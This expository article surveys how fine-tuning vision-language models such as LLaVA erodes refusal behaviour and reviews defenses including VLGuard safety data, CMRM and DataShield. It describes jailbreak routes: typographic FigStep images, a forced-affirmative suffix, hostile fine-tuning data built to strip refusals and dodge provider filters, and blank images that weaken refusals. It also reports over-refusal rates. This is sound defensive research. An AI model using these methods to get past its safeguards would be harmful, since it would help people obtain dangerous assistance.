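# Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods for vision-language models

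## Fine-tuning a vision-language model as a service

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Businesses adapt VLMs to their own work by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a fairly small set of new examples, such as photographs of machine parts labeled with their defects or scanned invoices with the totals typed out. Developers train most available VLMs to refuse at least some harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, but fine-tuning tends to weaken this behavior. Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods are meant to teach the model the new task while keeping its refusals. Providers that run fine-tuning for customers are best placed to use these methods.

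### From image to answer

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a fruit bowl and asks how many oranges are in it. LLaVA, the open VLM introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), processes the request with three networks. The image encoder, a pretrained network named CLIP, divides the photograph into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The projector converts each patch vector into one of the same length as the language backbone's word vectors. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix P, so the backbone received H = PZ, where Z is the encoder's output. The language backbone, a pretrained language model named Vicuna, takes the image vectors and the question's word vectors as one sequence and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on everything before it.

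LLaVA-1.5, the successor, has the same layout. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists its parts as Vicuna 1.5 (based on Meta's Llama 2), a CLIP encoder for images of 336 × 336 pixels, and a projector with two layers instead of one. The encoder splits the fruit bowl photograph into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so the backbone receives it as 24 × 24 = 576 vectors alongside a short question.

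The backbone learned to refuse harmful requests from text training, and nothing in this layout guarantees that it will also refuse when harmful content arrives through the projector. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes image vectors as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with text vectors, meaning that the backbone can use their meaning but its refusal training never covered them.

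Most direct evidence on fine-tuning and safety comes from LLaVA-1.5 and related models, which have about 7 to 13 billion parameters. These models are old by late 2026 standards, and each finding may or may not hold for newer ones.

Training does not update all three networks equally. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, until the frozen backbone could produce the captions. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector and the whole backbone on 158,000 examples of images paired with instructions and answers. The training loss covers only the tokens of the reference answer, and minimizing it raises the probability of each one given the image, the instruction and the preceding tokens. If hardly any reference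 answers are refusals, training pushes the model toward answering, which can cause a compliance bias, a tendency to answer every request.

MiniGPT-4 trains only the projector, and CogVLM adds new trainable modules inside each layer of the backbone while leaving the original weights unchanged. But updating the backbone is the common choice because it gives better results on visual tasks, as Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) noted in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, also described current practice as freezing the encoder and updating the projector and backbone. Together AI's commercial service updates only language-model parameters by default, and customers must ask for the image encoder to be updated as well, according to its *Vision fine-tuning* documentation. Training on a customer's data therefore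 changes the part of the model responsible for refusals.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Much of a backbone consists of large matrices. A layer takes an input vector x and computes Wx, where W holds the learned weights. In a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, many of these matrices are 4096 by 4096, so each has 16,777,216 weights. Full fine-tuning can update every weight.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W fixed and learns a small correction beside it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wrote the new matrix as

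W + BA

where, for this layer and a rank of 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. The layer now computes Wx + BAx. The product BA is as large as W, but training sets only the entries of the two thin matrices:

16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072

That is 1/128 of the full matrix, or about 0.8 percent. Doubling the rank doubles the count. The rank also limits the correction, since BAx can change the layer's output along at most 16 independent directions out of 4096. B starts at zero and A at random values, so BA is initially zero and fine-tuning starts from the exact model the developer released.

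Services favor LoRA because it reduces the memory and storage that fine-tuning requires. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used it to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With a rank of 4, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Together AI tells customers to expect a LoRA job on an 8-billion-parameter model with a few thousand examples to take 15 to 60 minutes.

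For safety work, it matters more that BA can be kept separate from W. A provider can store BA in its own file, add it to W for deployment, or subtract it again to recover the original weights. The provider can therefore measure, shrink or edit the change that the customer's data made to the layer. After full fine-tuning, anyone who kept the old weights can also recover the update by subtracting them from the new ones, but that update is as large as W.

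### Customer, data and provider

In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer uses the fine-tuned model, usually on the provider's machines. An example can be as simple as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024), which contains an instruction saying that the assistant identifies uncommon cheeses, a photograph, a question asking which cheese it shows, and the answer "Danbo". OpenAI promised better performance from as few as 100 such images and said that it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models.

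OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which it closed to new users in May 2026. Under its published schedule, remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down on January 14, along with their base models. Other companies still offer fine-tuning services. In October 2026, Together AI offered vision fine-tuning for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and Thinking Machines' *Tinker* supports a 235-billion-parameter Qwen VLM. Google Cloud's *Image tuning* suggests tuning Gemini models for uses such as product catalogs, factory inspection, and medical and satellite images.

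The provider wants the finished model to be accurate on the customer's task and to refuse harmful requests. It can add data, choose which weights may change and by how much, and alter the model before anyone uses it, but it doesn't know what is in the customer's file. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) defines this setting formally for text-only models, and the same definition applies to models that take images. The customer submits a mixture in which some percentage p of the examples pair a harmful request with a compliant answer, and the provider holds its own safety data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. This description covers three situations, which differ enough that a result for one is little evidence about the others.

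In the simplest case, the fine-tuning data is harmless (p = 0), as with the cheese photographs. No one is attacking the model, but fine-tuning still makes it refuse harmful requests less often, as *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) found for safe training data.

Fine-tuning data can also contain a few harmful items that nobody noticed. This can easily happen when a customer exports old chat logs or has a language model write the training conversations. LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data, a set of about 665,000 examples, had this problem. Zong and colleagues ran it through Llama-Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, which flagged 247 examples, and they expected the true number to be higher. The flagged examples were roughly one in 2,700, too few to find by skimming the data.

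In the hostile case, the customer builds the data to remove the model's refusals. Here p may be large, or the customer may pick examples that get past the provider's checks. One such check is an image filter that drops pictures of people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs, according to a Microsoft forum answer (Veeragoni, 2025). A defense that works well on cheese photographs has not been tested against an adversary, so its score there is weak evidence of how well it would work against one.

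All three cases assume that the provider does the training. Many VLMs, including Llama 4 and Qwen3-VL, have public weights, and anyone who downloads them has access to the parameters, architecture and gradients, which Ye and colleagues call white-box access. That person can avoid provider-side defenses by leaving out the safety data, unfreezing whatever the provider would have frozen, and skipping any repair afterwards.

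### Where the defenses act

The provider can step in at several points of a job, and each family of defenses belongs to one of them.

| When | What the provider works on | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data | Adds safety data to the customer's examples |
| During training | The trainable weights | Freezes parts of the backbone, or penalizes movement away from the original |
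| During training or just after it | The updates | Removes the part of each update that lies along safety-relevant directions |
| After training | The finished weights | Merges them with a safer model's weights, or restores selected ones |

The last two rows are similar, and some methods could go in either. In practice, only editing an update requires the provider to estimate the safety subspace, the set of directions thought to carry refusal behavior. The provider usually does this by running a small set of examples, called a calibration set, through the model. Taking a plain weighted average of two models only requires choosing how much weight to give each one.

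The provider can also defend the model before any customer arrives. Nguyen and colleagues divide the defenses for text-only models into those applied during the original safety training, during fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning. The first group tries to build a model whose refusals are hard to train away. The provider does this once and reuses the model for every customer, and only this kind of defense stays with the weights if they leave the provider's control. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these defenses are static, so enough training steps or a high enough learning rate (the size of each step) may still overcome them. The provider has to repeat repair after fine-tuning for every job, but can do it whatever settings the job used.

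### Refusals, over-refusals and accuracy

Three metrics measure the outcome of fine-tuning. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, often because they resemble harmful ones. Task accuracy is the share of the customer's test questions that the model gets right.

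In a hypothetical example, a customer inspects machine parts, and the provider tests three versions of the model on 200 harmful requests, 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, and 500 photographs of parts.

| | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a crude defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (of 200) | 20 | 90 | 4 |
| ASR | 10% | 45% | 2% |
| Harmless requests refused (of 250) | 50 | 10 | 125 |
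| Over-refusal | 20% | 4% | 50% |
| Parts judged correctly (of 500) | 300 | 450 | 440 |
| Task accuracy | 60% | 90% | 88% |

The crude defense looks excellent on ASR and task accuracy alone, but its over-refusal rate shows that much of its safety comes from refusing half of all requests that sound alarming. The drop in over-refusal from 20 to 4 percent in the second column is also misleading, because the model now answers more requests of every kind, including harmful ones.

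Real models can over-refuse that badly. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured over-refusal with harmless prompts, such as one asking where to buy a can of coke. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and its original system prompt (the standing instruction placed before each conversation) fully refused 38 percent of these prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent.

Papers also differ in what they count as an answer. Zong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals, while other groups had a second model judge the replies. Both methods misclassify some replies, but they make different kinds of errors.

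Four tests recur in this literature. XSTest is a text-only set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. The VLGuard test set, from Zong and colleagues, has 1,000 images in three groups: harmless images with harmless instructions, harmless images with harmful instructions, and harmful images. FigStep turns 500 questions on ten forbidden topics into images of harmful text and pairs each with a harmless written prompt. MM-SafetyBench, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), covers 13 scenarios with 5,040 image-text pairs. Each pair moves the question's key phrase into the image, as a generated picture, typed text or both.

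The image tests are included because a text-only test can greatly understate the ASR. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues put their illegal-activity questions to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 as plain text, the ASR was about 5 percent. When they moved the key phrase into a picture with a typed caption, it was 77 percent.

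## How much safety fine-tuning removes, and why

Researchers can measure how visual training changed a VLM's refusals by giving the same text-only requests to the VLM and to the language model that became its backbone. Image inputs cannot explain the drop in refusals, because neither model receives any.

### The backbone before and after

Zong and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 on LLaVA-1.5 and on MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama 2 Chat. They used XSTest and AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions. They tested the AdvBench instructions both alone and with a suffix telling the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". The table gives the percentage of prompts that each 7-billion-parameter model answered.

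| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (backbone) | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, full fine-tuning | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA | 10.6 | 82.3 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, full, cleaned data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA, cleaned data | 6.0 | 76.0 | 21.5 | 88.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat (backbone) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
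| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 19.0 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

Vicuna answered 19 of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 53. On plain AdvBench requests, the share answered rose by only about three percentage points. The size of the safety loss therefore depends heavily on the test, which may be why researchers disagree about it. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found hardly any loss in the backbone.

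LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on every harmful set, even though it trains far fewer weights. Zong and colleagues suggested that LoRA learns more readily from a few bad examples. But LoRA doesn't always do worse. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained text-only models both ways on harmless instructions, and full fine-tuning did more damage. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 53.5 to 84.4 percent of harmful requests after full fine-tuning, against 34.0 to 59.0 percent after LoRA. They repeated every run with three random seeds, and results for the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The 4.5-point gap between LLaVA's two XSTest scores could therefore easily be noise.

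For the cleaned-data rows, Zong and colleagues removed the 247 training examples that Llama-Guard had flagged, which included explicit sexual material, insults to religions and jailbreaking prompts, and trained LLaVA-1.5 again. The fully fine-tuned 7B model then answered 22.5 percent of XSTest's harmful prompts, down from 26.5 but still far above Vicuna's 9.5. The LoRA version improved more, from 31.0 to 21.5 percent. The fully fine-tuned 13B model's rate fell from 10.0 to 6.5 percent, close to its backbone's 5.5. The flagged examples clearly caused some of the loss of safety, but how much varied from one model to the next.

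Llama-Guard misses some harmful examples, so a stricter filter might have recovered more safety. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues tried one. They ran a newer Llama-Guard over every question and answer in LLaVA's training data and an image classifier over every picture, and dropped any example either one flagged. They then trained Llama 2 Chat into a VLM on what was left and tested it every 400 steps. The ASR on text requests still rose during training, from 10.4 to 54.4 percent. This average mostly reflects WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where the ASR rose from 10.9 to 58.1 percent. On SorryBench, the other text test, it rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent.

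On image tests, the finished model's attack success rate (ASR) was 96.2 percent. Llama 2 Chat cannot take images, so there is no earlier score to compare this with, and we can't conclude that fine-tuning caused an even larger loss of safety on images. The model may never have been able to refuse these requests.

### Newer models

More recent comparisons often start from a finished VLM, as a fine-tuning provider does. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with versions that other developers had fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. On jailbreak tests, the ASR rose by 11.53 points on average. Four of the seven pairs are below, with the ASR in percent before and after fine-tuning.

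| Original VLM | Fine-tuned version | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | R1-Onevision | 66.5 → 79.6 | 67.2 → 72.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | MM-Eureka | 59.6 → 60.1 | 71.4 → 72.2 |
| Kimi-VL | Kimi-VL-Thinking | 47.7 → 61.5 | 80.4 → 87.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | LLaVA-CoT | 38.5 → 72.3 | 55.8 → 84.8 |

Fine-tuning commonly reduces safety, but the size of the loss depends on the model and the training. MM-Eureka lost almost no safety, while LLaVA-CoT lost a great deal. *SafeMLRM* (2025) also reports a 25.89 percent higher attack success rate (ASR) in the answers of reasoning-tuned models than in those of their base VLMs.

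Medical training has a similar effect. Lingshu-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on medical data. In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) found it less safe than the original on both general and medical requests. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.475 out of 1 for written prompts and 0.2375 when FigStep moved the requests into images. In *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) observed that safety also declines when developers train a VLM on several visual tasks in turn. Audio models have the same problem. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on selected harmless audio data raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87.12 percent.

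Text-only tests can miss the loss of safety from fine-tuning. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B on racially stereotyping answers about photographs of faces. A second model rated the misalignment of its replies to unrelated questions on a scale of 0 to 100. With a LoRA rank of 8, the score was 1.19 on text questions and 39.12 on questions with images.

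Fine-tuning could remove more safety from the newest VLMs, because they refuse more harmful requests to begin with. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten released models. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0 percent of direct harmful requests in text, Gemma-4-31B 94.5 percent and InternVL3.5-8B 92.3 percent. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune these models, so these figures are only a baseline.

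### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations for the failures. They overlap, but each one makes a prediction of its own.

| Explanation | What went wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items in the data | The model learned from harmful examples | Removing those examples brings refusals back |
| Overwritten safety layers | Training changed the layers that produce refusals | Clean data does damage too, and protecting those layers prevents it |
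| Compliance bias | Training made the model readier to answer anything | The model also accepts more harmless requests, and it can still recognize harm |
| Images beyond the reach of refusals | The backbone learned to refuse text, and image inputs put it in unfamiliar internal states | The same weights refuse a request in text and answer it when an image is present |

Only the first three describe something that fine-tuning removes, because the fourth is a gap that can exist in a VLM before any customer trains it.

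### Which data does the damage

The cleaning experiments suggest that harmful items are not the whole explanation. Fine-tuning experiments with text-only data also suggest this, and they show which harmless data is risky. Cao and colleagues trained seven chat models on five harmless datasets, using LoRA and 1,600 examples each time. They counted refusal as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs, and Dolly, a similar set, did so in 18 of 21. School math problems and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken it. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B gave a plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after the same amount of training on math problems.

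If this carries over to images, a customer who wants short defect labels is a smaller risk than one who uploads open-ended conversations about pictures. The math problems were an exception in OLMo-2-13B, where they raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Short training runs are not safe either. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps.

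Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for the risky examples within a harmless dataset. Their method, which they tested on text models, starts from 100 harmful prompts, each paired with one compliant answer and one refusal. At a chosen layer, they average the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) over the compliant answers, do the same for the refusals, and subtract. The result is a compliance direction, v. Each training example then gets the score

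(h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where h(y′) is the mean activation for the answer in the training data and h(y) is the one for the answer the model would have given by itself. A high score means that the example pulls the model toward compliance. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues approximate h(y) with the activation at the last token of the prompt.

They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on different selections of 1,000 examples from Dolly and measured the ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests. The original model's ASR was 12.75 percent.

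| 1,000 Dolly examples used for training | ASR |
|---|---|
| Highest DataShield scores | 91.0% |
| Random | 37.0% |
| Rated safest by Llama-Guard | 66.75% |
| Lowest DataShield scores | 2.0% |

In the Llama-Guard row, the examples with the least harmful content did more damage than a random sample, so harmful content is a poor guide to which examples are dangerous. Removing examples by their compliance score works better but still leaves much of the damage. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the worst fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.75 to 32.5 percent, compared with 11.0 percent before fine-tuning.

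### Overwritten layers or a readier yes

Lee and colleagues proposed that visual training disturbs particular layers. Shen Li and colleagues had reported in 2024 that layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2 Chat matter most for recognizing and refusing harmful requests. Lee and colleagues put harmful questions to Llama 2 Chat and to the VLM they had trained from it, then computed the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states at each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was near 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest. It was already fairly low in layers 6 to 14 early in training.

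This is a correlation between two things that happened during the same training. Similarity was lowest outside the supposed safety layers, and some decline with depth is expected because every layer inherits changes from the layers below it. A hidden state can also move without losing anything that matters for safety. In models whose refusals had weakened, Cao and colleagues found that the hidden state at the end of a request had moved by a median of 0.54 times the original distance between the average states for harmful and harmless requests. The models still separated the two kinds of request as well as before. Freezing experiments are better evidence. Lee and colleagues found that freezing layers 6 to 14 reduced the loss of safety, mainly on text, while freezing the more heavily changed upper layers did not prevent it, but they called for further investigation before drawing a firm conclusion.

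If compliance bias explains the loss of safety, fine-tuned models should also refuse fewer harmless prompts, and they do. LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.2 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 74.0 percent for Vicuna. Lee and colleagues' VLM refused 19.6 percent of them, compared with 68.0 percent for Llama 2 Chat. Fine-tuning therefore removes some over-refusal too, which customers may welcome. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) also attributes the safety failures to compliance bias, because training on refusals reduced the failures even without carefully curated harmful content.

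A compliance bias has to be stored in some weights, so it could well be the behavior that results from overwriting the safety layers. The repair needed depends on whether the fine-tuned model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it can, the repair only has to restore refusals to the requests it recognizes as harmful; otherwise, the model has to relearn the difference.

For text prompts, a fine-tuned model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama3-8B before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate in its activations, but its activations on harmful prompts moved well toward compliance. That analysis covers one model and relies partly on visual inspection of plots. Cao and colleagues ran a stricter test on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Qwen3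 and Gemma-3. They trained a linear probe on each original model's hidden states to classify requests as harmful or harmless. They then applied the probe to the fine-tuned versions without retraining it, so it could not adapt to the changes.

The separation between harmful and harmless requests in the models' hidden states was measured at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the answer, where the model computes its first word. At the end of the request, the fine-tuned models kept between 97 and 113 percent of the original separation, including a model that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38 percent, against 87 percent for the others. The more harmful compliance had risen, the less separation remained there (a rank correlation of −0.87).

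After fine-tuning, these models still encode that a request is harmful, but this information has less effect on their answers. Cao and colleagues caution that a model may not use the information a probe finds in its hidden states. They tested only written requests, without images.

### When an image is present

Testing the fourth explanation requires a different comparison, which keeps the weights fixed and changes only the input. Liu, Shang and colleagues made this comparison in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) using VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written questions paired with harmless photographs that aren't needed to answer them. The unsafe rate is the share of replies that a judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, rated unsafe.

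| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Question and photograph | 61.53% |
| Question and blank image | 56.87% |
| Question and written caption | 5.52% |
| Question alone | 1.91% |

A blank image weakens the fine-tuned model's safety nearly as much as a real one. Forgetting during fine-tuning can't explain this, because the same fine-tuned weights refuse almost every question without an image.

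Liu, Shang and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift in the hidden states: any image moves them away from the region where the backbone learned to refuse. Their correction, CMRM, reverses the shift while the model is running and requires no training. For a given question, it computes the hidden state at the last token three times: with the real image (h_o), with a meaningless image (h_c), and with text only (h_t). It then replaces h_o with

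h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

at every layer. The difference in parentheses estimates what the mere presence of an image does, and α sets how much of it to undo. With α at 1, the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 61.53 to 3.15 percent. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 68.03 to 66.14 percent. A cheaper version, which uses one average shift for a whole dataset, reached 5.41 percent. Larger values of α often made the model less useful, and correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.94 percent of replies unsafe.

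CMRM adds no new knowledge about harm, so the fine-tuned weights must still contain the ability to refuse VLSafe's harmful questions. But the harm in VLSafe is always in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that LLaVA recognizes a harmful picture. The two usefulness benchmarks also don't measure over-refusal.

Some evidence suggests that LLaVA does not recognize harmful images well. Zou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 to separate safe from unsafe requests. The classifiers were right about 90 percent of the time when written captions replaced the images, but about 65 percent of the time with the images themselves, which is not far above guessing. A classifier trained on the text versions also labeled about 70 percent of the unsafe image requests as safe.

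Adding a blank image affects refusals much less in newer VLMs. Li and colleagues gave their ten models direct harmful requests with and without a blank image. The largest drop in refusals was 7.4 points, in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused slightly more often with the image. Images that convey the harm themselves remain a problem. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8 percent of the time when Li and colleagues showed it harmful scenes and asked, in neutral words, for the steps to perform the activity, compared with 89.2 percent when the image contained the harmful request as written text.

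A search for individual neurons that cause refusals found an average of 88 per model for text and between 0 and 9 for images. Switching off the text neurons substantially reduced refusals. Capturing safety took about 5 directions in activation space for text and at least 50 for images.

Replacing images with captions doesn't always help, either. In Lou and colleagues' test on MM-SafetyBench, it lowered the ASR of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 66.5 to 48.2 percent but raised Llama 3.2 Vision's from 38.5 to 58.5 percent. So the weakness with images is not inevitable in VLMs, and it may depend on the developer's safety training.

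### What this means for choosing a defense

Filtering harmful examples out of a customer's training file takes little effort and is worth doing, particularly before LoRA training, but much of the safety loss remains. Ranking examples by how far they push the model toward compliance, then removing the highest-scoring ones, prevents more of the loss. However, those examples may be the ones the customer wants the model to learn from, and the method is still unproven on image data.

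If the damage is in particular layers, the provider can freeze them during training or restore them afterward. If the model has become biased toward compliance, the provider can add refusals to the training data or remove the part of the update that pushes toward compliance. Either repair could be fairly small, since fine-tuned models still recognize harm in written requests. Both can also make the model refuse too much.

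Restoring a VLM's original weights can't supply a safety skill that the original model lacked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an attack success rate of 67.2 percent on FigStep, and fine-tuning it into R1-Onevision raised the rate to 72.2 percent. A perfect restoration would lower the rate by only five points, and the model would still answer about two thirds of the attacks. To do better, the provider has to add something new, such as safety data with images or a correction at inference time.

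## Adding multimodal safety examples to the training data

If training data with very few refusals makes a model too willing to answer, the obvious fix is to add refusals. Zong and colleagues did this in 2024 with VLGuard, the first public image-text safety dataset. Later researchers have mostly used VLGuard or criticized it.

### The VLGuard recipe

Zong and colleagues started with 2,000 images from five existing datasets. There were 900 personal photographs from Flickr, 500 images from a benchmark of hateful memes, 300 pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes, 200 deceptive advertisements and 100 political memes. They gave each image to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, with the same instructions every time:

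1. Decide whether the image is harmful.
2. If it is, assign it to a category, write an instruction about it, and refuse that instruction with an explanation.
3. If it isn't, write two instructions about it. One is an ordinary question, with a real answer. The other breaks OpenAI's usage policy, and the answer is a refusal.

One harmful image contains advice on a home cure for ringing in the ears. The instruction is to follow the advice, and the answer is a refusal because the advice doesn't come from a medical professional. One harmless image, of a woman near a musician, is paired with an ordinary question about what her expression suggests and a harmful request for personal details about the people in the picture.

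The training set has 977 harmful images with one pair each and 1,023 harmless images with two pairs each, which makes

977 + 2 × 1,023 = 3,023 pairs.

The safety examples include 2,000 refusals and 1,023 ordinary answers. Because every harmless image appears with both an answer and a refusal, the model can't learn to decide from the image alone whether to refuse.

Zong and colleagues used VLGuard in two ways. In mixed fine-tuning, they added it to LLaVA-1.5's visual instruction tuning data, where it made up about 0.3 percent of the total, and trained as usual. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they trained the finished LLaVA-1.5 for three passes over VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples drawn at random from the model's original training data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. A provider can use either method when fine-tuning on a customer's data, by mixing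 in safety examples beforehand or by running a short round of safety training afterwards.

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with full fine-tuning, as the percentage of requests that the model answered.

| Test | Original | Mixed | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VLGuard, harmless image with harmful instruction | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| VLGuard, harmful image | 72.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
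| AdvBench with suffix | 78.3 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 26.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 91.2 | 82.4 | 80.8 |

Mixing VLGuard into the training data raised accuracy on ScienceQA from 67.7 to 68.5 percent, and on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, from 55.2 to 56.8 percent. A post-hoc run with LoRA reached 67.9 percent on ScienceQA and 57.8 percent on VizWiz. However, the last row of the table shows that the model refused about ten more of every hundred harmless prompts, though it still refused fewer than its backbone, Vicuna.

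MiniGPT-v2 improved less. After mixed training it still answered 10.2 percent of the harmful images, down from 87.3 percent.

The FigStep result is the most striking and the easiest to overrate, because every FigStep image comes with the same written prompt, which asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list. A model that learned to refuse this one kind of request would score 0 without becoming much safer in general.

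Zong and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to test how far the refusals generalize. In the first, they varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 images. A small amount was enough for the model to refuse most plain harmful requests, and more data mainly helped against the AdvBench suffix. In the second, they trained on 500 images with everything related to privacy removed, and the ASR on harmful privacy images still fell to 0. The model therefore doesn't need an example of every kind of harm, which is useful for providers, but a model that had learned a much cruder rule could produce the same result.

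### Why the ordinary examples matter

The post-hoc recipe needs its 5,000 ordinary examples because the model refuses far too often without them. Zong and colleagues compared four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The visual score is the average of the ScienceQA and VizWiz scores.

| Training data | XSTest, harmless answered | XSTest, harmful answered | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.2% | 26.5% | 61.4 |
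| VLGuard only | 41.6% | 0.0% | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.8% | 6.0% | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 Alpaca examples | 81.1% | 8.5% | 61.5 |

With VLGuard alone, two thirds of the training answers are refusals, and the trained model rejected harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. Its visual score didn't change, because science questions and household photographs don't sound alarming enough to trigger the new refusals. A provider who checked only visual accuracy would have missed the problem and released the model.

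The text-only Alpaca dataset worked about as well as LLaVA's own data, so the ordinary examples apparently only need to teach the model to answer most requests.

### Text-only safety data

Text refusals are much easier to collect than image-text ones, and several sets already existed in 2024. Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with one of these sets and kept the same 5,000 LLaVA examples. The model stopped answering plain AdvBench requests, but the attack success rate on FigStep fell only from 90.4 to 87.0 percent. The model also still answered 85.1 percent of VLGuard's harmful instructions about harmless images, compared with 87.5 percent before.

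A later result complicates this. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, also trained on text requests, 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless, but attached an all-black image to each one. The FigStep ASR of LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 50.0 to 3.6 percent. (Zong and colleagues had measured 92.9 percent for the same original model by looking for refusal phrases. Ding and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which is more lenient.)

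The black image may explain the difference. In the earlier experiment, every refusal came without an image and nearly every ordinary answer came with one, so the model learned from the data that an image meant it should answer. Adding a black image to every request removes that cue. This explanation also fits the finding that a blank image alone stops most of LLaVA's refusals.

This approach doesn't work reliably, though. On InternVL2.5-8B, a newer model, the same kind of training only lowered the FigStep ASR from 38.8 to 30.6 percent, while VLGuard lowered it to 0. Training on black images also can't teach a model anything about images that are themselves harmful.

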